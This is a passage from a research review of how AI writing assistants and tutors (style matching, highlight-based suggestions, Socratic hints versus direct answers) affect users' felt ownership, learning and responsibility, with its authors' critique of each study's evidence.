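| Email | None | 5.58 | 5.68 | +0.10 |
| Proposal | Ordinary suggestions | 4.43 | 4.77 | +0.34 |
| Job application letter | "Emma" | 4.35 | 5.21 | +0.86 |

Style matching had a clear effect only on the letter, where ownership was 0.47 points below that of the email with matching and 1.23 points below without it. The difference for the proposal could easily have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the coach helped with tone while the matching made the text sound like the writer. An equally good explanation is that people care more about sounding like themselves in a letter about themselves, and the study's design can't distinguish the two.

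The drafts suggest how the writing samples had their effect. Without a sample, "Emma" used stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", and sometimes sounded more confident than the surrounding text. With a sample, the suggestions were closer to the person's level of formality and sentence rhythm. A sample could also lead to unsuitable wording. One participant supplied a short story about gardening, and their job application came to include the phrase "akin to breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes".

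People who uploaded a sample may also have felt that they had contributed something personal to the assistant. Scores for the email were similar, so uploading probably didn't make people feel more ownership of everything they wrote. It could still have made them feel more attached to the texts that drew on the sample.

### Building suggestions from what people highlight

In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that another kind of personalisation reduced ownership. Their 46 participants read two newspaper articles on opposite sides of a question, such as whether social media is good for society, and could highlight passages as they read. They then wrote an argumentative essay of 350 to 500 words. For 24 participants, the AI based its suggestions only on the passages they had highlighted, while for the other 22 it used the full articles. All participants knew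 which of these sources the AI was using for them.

| Average result | Suggestions from highlights | Suggestions from full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 3.72 | 4.80 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 4.39 | 5.38 |
| Credit to oneself (1–7) | 4.64 | 5.42 |
| Share of the articles highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| Reading time | 9.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Edits while writing | 588 | 1,847 |
| Share of the essay that was unrevised AI text | 92% | 71% |

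People whose highlights shaped the suggestions spent longer reading and marked about nine times as much text, yet they felt less ownership of the essay. Qin and colleagues argue that highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI" rather than of understanding the articles. Within this group, people who highlighted more also accepted a larger share of the suggestions and felt less ownership. The extra reading time counts against the idea that putting any kind of effort into a text makes it feel like one's own, though people did not say the reading had been harder.

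The study had 46 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9 points for the ownership gap, so the true loss could be slight or very large. The researchers also compared the groups on about 20 measures, and the evidence for lower ownership (p = 0.011) is weaker than the evidence that people highlighted more and relied more on AI text. Everyone wrote an argument from sources, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with stories or personal letters.

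The study also can't compare personalised help with no help, because both groups used AI heavily. Even people who got suggestions from the full articles left 71% of their essay as the AI had written it.

### Why matching a voice and selecting content might differ

The two kinds of personalisation affected different stages of the work. In Zhang and colleagues' editor, people were already writing when they asked for a sentence, and style matching changed only its wording. With highlighting, people chose their evidence while reading. Once they had marked what they wanted, they may have felt that they had finished choosing and left the AI to build the argument. But someone who marks almost half of two articles has not narrowed them down much, so the AI still had to decide what was important.

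The two experiments also differed greatly in how much of the text came from AI. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions made up about 30% of the documents, so participants who liked the matched style still wrote most of the text. In the highlighting experiment, people whose essays were 92% unrevised AI text had written little that could feel like theirs, however well the suggestions suited them. They did not rate the suggestions as closer to their own ideas than the other group did.

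Personalising content, and not only style, can increase users' sense of ownership. In *Vibe Interventions*, 300 people received a small app to help them walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. In most conditions, a language model built the app, and the researchers varied whether the model was given the person's interests and whether the person could ask for changes. People felt more ownership of a generated app that used their interests than of one that did not. The model built the whole app either way, so personalising the content did not replace anything the user would otherwise have done.

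The difference may therefore depend on whether personalisation makes choices that users would otherwise make themselves. This would also explain why highlighting did harm in a task where people normally choose and arrange the evidence themselves. This is still a guess, because the studies differed in many other ways. *Vibe Interventions* also notes that Draxler and colleagues found no increase in ownership of text from personalisation alone.

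Letting people revise the generated app had no detectable effect on their sense of ownership, and people who made more revisions reported less ownership. Dissatisfied people probably asked for more changes, so the revisions may not have caused the lower ownership. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an edit button is enough to make people feel like authors.

### Authorship or only the feeling of it

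Felt ownership often moves in the same direction as a person's actual contribution, but style matching seems to be an exception.

| Design change | Felt ownership | AI wording in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Comments instead of chat (Lou and colleagues) | Higher | Less pasted at a time |
| Rough instead of fluent suggestions (Zhou and Sterman) | Unclear | Less kept from each suggestion |
| Suggestions from highlights instead of full articles (Qin and colleagues) | Lower | More |
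| Suggestions in the writer's own style (Zhang and colleagues) | Higher | More |

Style matching increased the AI's share of the text by an average of about 5 percentage points across all three documents. If the unaided emails contained no AI text, the increase in the other two documents was about 7 points. People therefore felt more ownership of documents in which they had written less of the text.

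Zhang and colleagues see this as a success because people experienced the suggestions as extensions of what they wanted to say. They have a point, because a word count can't show whose ideas a sentence expresses. A person who accepts a sentence because it says what they meant may be more committed to it than someone who accepts a stock phrase to fill a gap. If matching keeps out boasts the writer would never make, the writer may also be able to endorse the text more honestly.

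But the study did not show that people contributed more ideas or thought harder about the suggestions they accepted. A familiar style may simply make a suggestion easier to accept. People are also not always good judges of their own voice, as Baumler and colleagues found when people edited AI drafts. On this evidence, style matching restores some of the feeling of authorship but slightly reduces the writer's share of the words.

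The difference matters most when a suggestion contains a factual claim. Suppose the library volunteer gives an assistant some old newsletters to learn from, and it writes in the same chatty tone that a third of the neighbours can't get online at home. The volunteer might have noticed that they hadn't written the figure if it were in stiff official prose, but in their own voice they might take it for something they already knew. They might equally check it because they feel answerable for the letter. None of these experiments measured whether people checked claims.

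A company that judged its assistant only by users' ownership ratings would have a reason to add style matching, and might not notice that people were writing less. Permanently colouring AI text could reveal this, because AI sentences would stay orange even when they matched the writer's style. But the colouring might also reduce the sense of ownership that style matching had restored.

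## Trials of hints and questions against direct answers

The writing experiments mostly compared ways of supplying text. Education researchers have tested whether the assistant should supply the answer at all, usually in mathematics or programming. Some of their trials are larger than any of the writing experiments, but almost all measured what people learned rather than whether the work felt like theirs.

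### One algebra problem, three kinds of help

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students this practice problem: find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

In answer-giving mode, the assistant replies that the line is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, perhaps with the working, and the student can copy the whole reply without reading it. The working uses the fact that parallel lines have the same slope. Rewriting the given equation as y = (2/3)x + 5/3 shows that this slope is 2/3, so the new line is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to the answer.

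In hint mode, the assistant might point out that parallel lines have the same slope and leave the rest to the student. In Socratic mode, it might ask what the student knows about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student then mistakes the 2 in front of the x for the slope, it might ask what the equation looks like with y alone on one side.

| Step | Answer-giving | Hint | Socratic |
|---|---|---|---|
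| Recall that parallel lines share a slope | Assistant | Assistant | Student, when asked |
| Find the slope, 2/3 | Assistant | Student | Student |
| Combine the slope and the point in an equation | Assistant | Student | Student |
| Simplify | Assistant | Student | Student |
| Decide what to do next | Assistant | Student, after the hint | Mostly assistant |

The student does more of the mathematics in Socratic mode than in hint mode, but less of the planning, because each question reveals the next step.

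### A trial in a Turkish high school

Bastani and colleagues ran their trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then sat a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the practice ones. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chat (GPT Base), a modified version (GPT Tutor), or only their textbook and notes.

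GPT Tutor had instructions to ask for the student's work first, reveal as little as possible and never give the full solution, so it combined hint mode with some Socratic questioning. Teachers gave it the correct solution, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The table shows the average score without AI and the estimated scores with each assistant, all out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
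|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its hints prevented the drop in exam scores, but its users did only about as well on the exam as students who had just a textbook.

Only GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers. GPT Base answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly when the researchers tested it, so its mistakes might have misled students. But its reasoning errors on a practice problem did not reliably lower scores on the matching exam problem. During practice, its arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered their scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. Bastani and colleagues conclude that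 students were copying, which fits the students' most common request, "What is the answer?"

The explanation is convincing for 2023, but it is unclear how much harm a more reliable model would do. For problems that GPT Base always answered correctly, the same analysis estimates an exam loss of 3.5 points, and the true figure could be zero. But students might copy even more from an assistant that is always right.

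The students also misjudged their own learning. Those who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than students without AI, but their scores were no higher. The students were not asked about ownership, agency or responsibility. Still, if students can't tell minutes later whether they have learned something, researchers should be cautious about treating students' feeling that they did the work as evidence that they did.

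### Solving and skipping after the AI is removed

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a set of problems, and others worked alone. The assistant already had the solutions to these problems, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

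Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

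The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test with the AI's answers. This removed 41 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, which left more weak mathematicians in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took an unaided pretest, and the researchers excluded 41 people from each group. The gap between the groups' solve rates shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the gap between their skip rates could have been due to chance. In the reading experiment, which also used an unaided pretest, both gaps were statistically significant.

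After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

| Reported use | People | Solved at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% |

People who asked for answers also skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints. Liu and colleagues warn that the differences are not necessarily causal, because people chose how to use the assistant.

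The 37 people who ignored the AI worked unaided throughout, just like the group that never had AI, but solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. Their lead probably reflects the kind of people they were, such as more able or more determined. The pretest found no significant differences between the groups, but with only three easy problems it could detect little. A similar difference between people could account for the 11-point gap between those who chose to ask for hints and those who asked for answers. To measure the effect of hints, researchers would have to assign some people at random to an assistant that gives only hints.

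Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. Instant answers may make unaided work seem slow, and people who never struggle may not find out what they can do. The second reason is closely related to the sense of agency, but the experiments measured only solving and skipping.

### Newer trials of Socratic tutors

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 adults who could not yet turn a word problem about fencing into an equation, and gave them three such problems. Participants tried each problem, then received the form of help they had been randomly assigned: the correct equation, the equation with a standard explanation, the equation with both that explanation and one of their own error, or a Socratic chat. The Socratic tutor gave the answer if the person had not found it after six replies.

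In one problem, 500 feet of fencing had to enclose a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gap for a gate in one side. A participant began with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, then how the gate would change it. When the participant removed a whole side, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it. The participant then wrote the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

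The tutor led people to the right equation after 64% of their errors. People who used it later scored 9 percentage points higher on harder versions of the practice problems than people who had read explanations. They also reported less frustration and more interest, although their sessions took 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the others. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutoring would take longer, feel more burdensome and bring no benefit, so their expectations don't explain the benefit they found.

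The learning result is fragile, however. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and there was no advantage on two questions that tested other skills. The planned comparison was with explanations, not with the answer alone. The extra six minutes could also explain the gain, since people in the other groups might have learned as much from three more problems. The lower frustration is harder to attribute to time, and effort justification doesn't explain it well either, because people found the longer session less of a burden. The published results cover learning and people's experience of the session, but not whether they felt the equations were theirs.

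In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) followed students for longer, across three programming labs over six weeks in a graduate robotics course. They randomly assigned students to one of two tutors. One replied with open-ended questions. The other gave answers, but first made students improve any prompt that was vague or only asked for a solution. The analysis covers the 66 students who attended the third lab.

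Students with the Socratic tutor did worse on the tasks in the first lab but not in the later ones. In the third lab, their test scores improved by 0.72 standard deviations more than the other students' scores, but they had started that lab 0.52 behind and finished only about 0.20 ahead. Part of the gain may be regression to the mean, since students who happen to score badly on one test tend to do better on the next, whatever help they get.

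Afterwards, 52 of the students used an unrestricted version of the chatbot for a three-week project. Of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 mainly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with four of the 23 who had used the other tutor. This suggests that a Socratic tutor can change how people later use an unrestricted assistant, though the sample was small and students chose whether to use the project chatbot.

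Each project group then took a 45-minute oral exam on the theory behind its work. Groups with more members who had asked such questions did better than groups with more members who had mainly asked for help with errors. People interviewed by Chen and Gero said that owning a text includes being able to defend it under questioning, so an oral exam measures something closer to authorship than a multiple-choice test does. But the link between prompts and exam results is a correlation, and Brender and colleagues did not ask students about ownership, agency or responsibility.

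In *Beyond Automation*, Degen and Asanov studied a task with no single right answer. Sixty-five trainee teachers in Germany developed a research question with either a Socratic tutor or a chatbot that had no special instructions. Those with the tutor reported more support for critical, independent and reflective thinking. Support for independent thinking is related to agency, but the trainees were rating the tool. A person may recognise that a chatbot is meant to make them think and still not think more independently, or not feel that the resulting question is their own.

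*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) provides broader evidence that AI built for a course can help students. The trial's assistants included Socratic coaches and tools that explained concepts or gave out practice-exam answers one at a time, so the trial doesn't show that questions work better than answers.

### Results that favour direct answers

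The clearest result against Socratic mode comes from Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes, in *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*. Fifty people learned about nuclear safety procedures, a subject they knew nothing about. They watched a video and then answered questions with an unrestricted chatbot, a Socratic one that gave hints but no final answers, or a system without chat that adjusted the difficulty based on brain activity recorded by a headband.

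People with the unrestricted chatbot improved more than either of the other groups, by a large margin of more than 0.8 standard deviations. Most of them just looked up answers. People with the Socratic chatbot first tried to reason from the hints but gradually disengaged. The headband showed the most mental engagement in the group with adjusted difficulty, but that group learned less than the group with the unrestricted chatbot.

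Clin Deffarges and colleagues think the unrestricted chatbot did well because the test immediately followed the training, so it may not have produced deeper learning. That is plausible, but only a later test could confirm it. The subject may matter just as much. A student who knows what a slope is can work out the equation of a parallel line, but nobody can work out which valve a procedure says to close first, so questions are a poor way to teach such facts.

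*An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) measured learning and brain activity in high-school students and found no significant differences in brain activity between ways of using AI. Neither measure shows whether the students felt in control.

Complete solutions can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with worked solutions from ChatGPT, with help written by human tutors, or with no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT and by about 2% without help. Asher and colleagues also found that people who saw only the correct equation learned about as much as those who also got an explanation. In their experiment, people had to attempt the problem before seeing the answer, whereas students using GPT Base could ask for it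 immediately. The timing of an answer may therefore matter as much as whether people receive one.

### Asking before telling in decision aids

Researchers have also tested similar ideas with people who want to make a good decision rather than pass an exam. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically sound. Some received an explanation of the AI's verdict, others received the same information as a question, and others received no feedback. For example, if a statement claimed that Saturday opening must have caused a rise in library visits because the rise came afterwards, the question might be whether one event following another shows that the first caused the second.

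People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than people in either of the other groups. But the AI was always right, so the experiment can't show whether questions help people notice when an AI is wrong. A question based on a false premise might mislead them just as an explanation would. The paper mainly measured accuracy, not ownership or responsibility. According to an MIT Media Lab project page on a similar study of 210 people, questions also made users more eager to check information against other sources. That eagerness is closer to accepting responsibility than a test score is, though users may not actually check.

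Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues published the best-known test of this in 2021, with 199 people. They compared ordinary AI recommendations and explanations with three designs meant to interrupt quick acceptance, which made people decide first, ask for the advice, or wait for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that were most effective at this, and the benefits were greater for those who enjoy demanding thought.

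Later work suggests that deciding before seeing the AI's answer is not enough to make people learn. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) tested several forms of AI advice, all of which improved decisions while the advice was available. People did not learn when they made their own choice and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, which the researchers had not expected. Deciding first may do little for people who then simply adopt the AI's answer. People did learn when they got an explanation without a recommendation and had to draw the conclusion themselves.

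An assistant may also be able to give its answer and still make people think. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrasted the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. These improved people's decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making decisions less accurate. In the fencing problems, explaining people's own errors added nothing, but those people had already read a standard explanation, so the two findings need not conflict.

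In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) tried the commit-first approach in an online data science course. Each of the 97 students compared a correct program with a faulty one and wrote a hint to help the faulty program's author. One group worked alone, another could look at an AI-written hint at any time, and a third wrote a hint before seeing the AI's, then revised their own.

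The group that wrote first produced the best hints and found more of the mistakes than the group without AI. They took more than twice as long as the others in the first week, but not in the second. Their final test scores were no higher, and they still copied some of the redundancies and errors in the AI's hints. Singh and colleagues measured the quality of the work, the time it took, learning, and students' views of the exercise, but not whether the students felt the revised hints were still theirs.

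### From learning to authorship

Most of the case for hints and questions as a way to protect authorship is an inference from studies of something else.

| Study | What it mainly measured | Closest measure to ownership, agency or responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice and exam scores | Beliefs about one's own learning |
| Liu and colleagues | Solving and skipping | Persistence |
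| Asher and colleagues | Test scores, time, interest, frustration | None |
| Brender and colleagues | Lab work, tests, prompts | Ability to explain a project |
| Degen and Asanov | Ratings of the tutor | Support for independent thinking |
| Clin Deffarges and colleagues | Test scores, brain signals | None |
| Danry and colleagues | Spotting bad logic | A wish to check, in a related study |
| Singh and colleagues | Quality of hints, test scores, time | None |

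The inference has three steps. If an assistant withholds the answer, the user has to do more of the work. The user then understands the result better. Because they did the work and understand the result, they feel that it is theirs and are willing to answer for it. The trials support the first step fairly well and the second some of the time, but they don't test the third.

The best reasons to expect Socratic mode to increase felt ownership come from two experiments outside tutoring. Bui and colleagues found that people felt more ownership of personal writing when an assistant asked questions than when it completed their sentences. Chen and Gero found that ownership averaged 2.00 out of 5 with ordinary ChatGPT and was higher with all of their restrictive designs, including the strictly Socratic Elenchus. It was also higher when people wrote alone. However, neither result concerns willingness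 to answer for mistakes.

Ownership results can also depend on how ownership is measured. In Chen and Gero's study, User Echo, which requires a tentative answer from the user first, raised average ownership ratings only a little. But when participants later named the design that had given them the greatest sense of ownership, User Echo was the second most common choice.

Learning from a piece of work is also different from being its author. A student may completely understand a worked solution that someone else wrote, and a novelist can write a bad chapter alone and learn nothing from it. In the fencing dialogue, the participant wrote the correct equation after the tutor had split the problem into parts and all but pointed to the mistake. The participant might overlook that help.

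This matters more for writing than for algebra. An algebra tutor steers students towards an answer that is correct whoever finds it, but a funding request has no single correct answer, so an assistant's questions about lonely villagers may lead the library volunteer to write up the assistant's argument in their own words. Questions could therefore increase users' sense of authorship more than their actual authorship, much as style matching did.

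Tutoring trials could fill most of this gap by adding the six short items used in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of people preparing for a negotiation. Three of the items measure agency, such as whether people felt free to ignore suggestions. The other three measure whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether it reflected their own reasoning, and whether they felt responsible for its content. All six would take about a minute, though trials should report the responsibility item separately.

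### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

If a volunteer has an hour left before a charity's deadline and the assistant asks questions when it could write the request, its designer has put the volunteer's sense of authorship ahead of their time, even though the volunteer didn't ask for a lesson. This objection is weaker in schools, where students have enrolled to learn and teachers are responsible for seeing that they do. It is stronger for adults at work, because answering questions definitely takes them longer and the evidence that it benefits their sense of authorship is uncertain.

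Students react differently to being questioned. In Brender and colleagues' study, students rated the Socratic tutor as less useful for learning than the tutor that improved their prompts, even though they learned at least as much with it. *Guiding, Not Solving*, by Wang, Anand and Tan, describes a pilot with 42 secondary-school students. Many liked programming hints that did not give away the solution, but about 15% became frustrated when they were badly stuck. One said, "Sometimes I just need a little push, not a whole conversation." The pilot recorded greater confidence in debugging, but no group got direct answers, so it can't show whether the students would have preferred them.

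Even people who like hints want different kinds. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, Jangra and Muresan (2025) gave 41 people hints for short science questions. Participants valued hints written in advance for giving background, and hints adapted to their wrong answers for getting them to the solution faster. They rated only about 27% of the hints as informative. A badly chosen hint wastes the user's time, which may explain some of the annoyance people express about withholding answers in general.

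Asher and colleagues' participants were less frustrated with questions than with explanations. The tutor stepped in only after they made a mistake, and it gave the answer if they stayed stuck. People who corrected more of their errors also reported less frustration. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people mind questions less when the questions help them correct their errors. Human tutors seem to judge during a session whether questions are helping. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, human tutors supervised messages drafted by an AI system called LearnLM. They praised its questions, but often had to override them when students lost patience.

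Ratings also leave out people who stop using an assistant. Bastani and colleagues found that students were equally likely to attend with and without AI, but these were school lessons, and staff stopped students from opening other websites. Outside such settings, avoiding a tutor is easy. Asher and colleagues describe Oreopoulos and Low's two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withholds answers, in 18 American middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but they typically used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as with the same company's exercises without AI.

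In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), an instructor who built a Socratic chatbot for about fifteen students reports that it was excellent for those willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) notes that the tutor's designers have not yet measured how much restriction students will tolerate before abandoning it. They plan to compare the tutor with a version that explains answers and with no tutor, and to test students without help two weeks later. That trial would separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of a good tutor much better than the Turkish trial did.

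One compromise is to let users choose, and many people will evidently accept hints when the answer is one click away. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 885 programming students used an assistant that withheld code unless they pressed a button marked "See Solution". Their teachers had told them they were free to use the button. Half never used it in any of the three tasks, 36% used it in one or two, and 14% used it in all three.

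Letting students choose whether to see solutions may not protect those who most need protection. Students who looked at all three solutions averaged 66% in supervised exams, compared with 73% among those who looked at none. Students in the lowest-scoring quarter of the course were twice as likely as those in the highest to look at all three. Looking didn't necessarily lower their marks, since weaker students may have needed more help. Students' reasons for looking included being stuck, lack of time, poor self-control and curiosity. A student who gives in to temptation might prefer an assistant that makes solutions harder to reach, but one who has tried everything and is still stuck has a good reason to look.

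Liu and colleagues doubt that Socratic modes can do much about this. They call such measures "band-aids" because people are still tempted to hand over the work outside those modes. They want developers to train assistants to support people's long-term abilities instead. But an assistant trained to put a person's growth ahead of their request would be more paternalistic than a mode the person can switch off.

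Users could also choose a restriction in advance. For example, the volunteer might tell the assistant to ask about the villagers first and to write the paragraph only on a second request. This would leave the decision with the volunteer but make a hasty one slightly harder. The added control might also increase ownership, but none of these trials compared people who chose a restriction with people who had it imposed on them.

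## Interviews, surveys and evidence from assistants in use

Outside experiments, people choose their own mode of assistance, and they may choose differently for a work email than for a short story. Interviews with writers help explain these choices. Tests of commercial assistants show what the products will do when a user wants to skip the work.

### The part a writer wants to keep

Reza and colleagues reviewed 109 papers and interviewed 15 writers from a range of fields about which parts of writing they would hand to an AI. The writers felt most strongly about whatever they saw as their main contribution and were fairly relaxed about the rest.

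One participant wrote research papers and literary fiction. They were content to delegate most of a paper because the conventions are rigid and they had already done the interesting work in the research. In fiction, they felt the most ownership over "sentences themselves and how sentences are sculpted", and the least over ideas, which they thought were often already circulating in the culture. Since the same person described both, the contrast must come largely from the kind of writing rather than from different opinions about AI.

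The stakes also affected how much writers handed over. Another participant would give an AI "almost all the work" on an unimportant email, but on an important project would treat it like an editor whose changes they could accept or reject. A third let Gmail finish emails with "Yours sincerely" and noticed the irony of pressing Tab to be sincere. Writers who were short of time also handed over more, for example by having ChatGPT turn messy bullet points into a letter.

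| Kind of writing | What writers wanted to keep | What they would hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Routine email | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Research paper | The ideas and the logic | Standard structure, grammar, much of the prose |
| Literary fiction | The sentences and the voice | Some background and early ideas |
| Message to someone in distress | The intention and their own experience | Help with starting, and some of the phrasing |

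The last row comes from the *PeerPen* interviews described below. The table simplifies, and individual writers made some unusual choices about what they wanted help with. A hobbyist fantasy writer wanted to write all the dialogue and the characters' thoughts, but would take help describing scenes, which they felt they were bad at.

If people don't care whether a routine email feels like their own, they gain little from a design that strengthens that feeling. This may partly explain why people in Li and colleagues' experiment were willing to give up pay for an AI draft that felt less like theirs.

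The interviews also complicate the finding that suggestions in a writer's own style increase ownership. One professional writer said they would "feel a little violated" if an AI trained itself on their style and tried to copy it. Zhang and colleagues found the increase mainly in job application letters, a form in which few people have spent years developing a voice. The professional writer was imagining such a tool, though, and might react differently after using one.

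### Messages whose value depends on who wrote them

Part of the value of a message of comfort is that it shows somebody took the trouble to write it, whereas a funding request can succeed whoever wrote it. *PeerPen* studied the use of a writing assistant for such messages with 15 people who had taken part in online mental health communities. On a copy of the Reddit website, each participant answered four or five real posts, some from people with suicidal thoughts. One button drafted a whole reply, and another suggested changes to an existing reply, which the writer could accept one at a time.

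Participants generally found the help useful. Eight of the 15 mainly read such communities and rarely replied, often because they were afraid of saying the wrong thing. Several of them said the tool would make them more willing to answer. Participants also liked being able to accept some suggested changes and ignore others. One participant, who preferred to write first and then ask for improvements, described the result as "about a 50-50 effort".

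On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the revised replies an average of 4.33 for keeping the content of their own version and 4.22 for keeping its style. These two ratings varied the most from reply to reply, so some revisions evidently no longer sounded like the person who had started them.

The paper concludes that ownership depended on who began and directed the writing, rather than on how much text the AI supplied. But the interviews, like the experiments on drafting order, can't separate these two factors. Elsewhere, the paper itself ties ownership to how much of the final text came from the user.

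Some participants objected for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reply or how much of it the AI wrote. One said that sending an AI's message would feel like "cheating the system, not really helping someone". Two said they would normally mention their own experiences, which the assistant didn't have. Another would use the tool to answer an anonymous stranger but not somebody they knew, and worried that it removed the need to imagine how the other person felt. If so, the assistant saves the writer some effort that the recipient would have wanted them to make.

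Participants also expected the tool to harm people who never use it. If many members of a community wrote with AI, readers might start to doubt replies that a person had written alone. The paper calls this "authorship spillover". It is a prediction, since nobody in the study received a reply and the tool was never released to a real community. Writers' ratings of their own text would not measure this effect, because readers may doubt a message even when its writer feels sure it is theirs.

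### Sliders that did nothing

*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* gives an example of a gap between feeling in control and being in control. Nine professional creative writers and nine people who didn't write creatively for a living spent 15 minutes on a story with one of three assistants. All three used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to continue the story by up to about 100 words when asked, and they differed only in appearance. One looked like a chat with a helper called Wordsworth, another was a sparkling quill, and the third had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity.

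The researchers made the menus and sliders fake, with no effect on the text, so that all three assistants would work the same way. Five of the six people who had them still treated them as important ways of controlling the AI. One said, "I feel better in general if I have more control over my work." They might have noticed that the sliders did nothing if they had used them for longer than 15 minutes, but that is enough time to write a short letter. A company that asked these users whether they felt in control would have counted the fake sliders as a success.

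Other participants based their sense of control on influence they actually had. One felt in charge because they had deleted the sentences they disliked and edited the others. Five mentioned steering the AI through the text they had already written. Every participant could do this, and it was the only way to influence what the AI wrote next, so most either overlooked this control or didn't think it worth mentioning.

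When discussing ownership, participants appealed to their ideas, style or effort. Those who didn't write professionally tended to say that a text was theirs if the ideas were. The professionals cared more about the words, and one suggested judging ownership by how much AI text a writer had kept unchanged. Another thought they would need to have "sweated it out" for a text to be theirs, and wondered whether this was a kind of Calvinism. That is close to effort justification, though the participant was aware of it and slightly suspicious of it. A third compared AI writing to adding an egg to shop-bought pancake batter, which gives the paper its title.

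The evidence for a difference between professionals and others is only suggestive. The researchers found so few other differences between the groups that they analysed them together. The hobbyist interviewed by Reza and colleagues was also an exception, who let the assistant supply ideas but wrote the sentences without it.

The two studies' findings are more similar on how AI text should be added to a document. Reza and colleagues' participants wanted suggestions that they could accept, change or reject, and felt they would lose ownership if the AI wrote directly into their document. One of the professionals in the slider study no longer felt like the sole author for this reason, and compared the experience to a game in which players take turns adding a sentence. Writers also wanted to be able to turn the AI off while concentrating, and the novelist wanted to turn off particular corrections,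 since a comma splice in fiction may be deliberate.

Nearly everyone wanted the final say, but this is a weak requirement, because even the library volunteer who glances at 300 words from an assistant and presses "send" meets it. One of Reza and colleagues' participants set a higher standard. They described working with AI as a negotiation in which the writer thinks about a suggestion and then decides to accept it, and they saw that decision as the source of ownership. Under this standard, an accept button preserves ownership only if people think before they press it.

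### A survey of people who accept or change AI output

Interviews with 15 or 18 people can't show how common these attitudes are. Baldeo's 2026 study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation*, surveyed 1,923 working adults about their use of AI, their confidence and whether they felt the ideas were theirs. People who relied more on AI reported less confidence. Those who changed its output tended to report more confidence and more ownership than those who accepted it.

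The link between editing and confidence may not be causal, but two accounts treat it as if it were. AfroTech, a technology news site, opens its report by saying that the use of generative AI "affects user confidence". A press release from ID Quotient Advisory Group, the firm in Baldeo's contact address, is more upbeat but also says that AI's impact depends on whether people "remain mentally present while using it".

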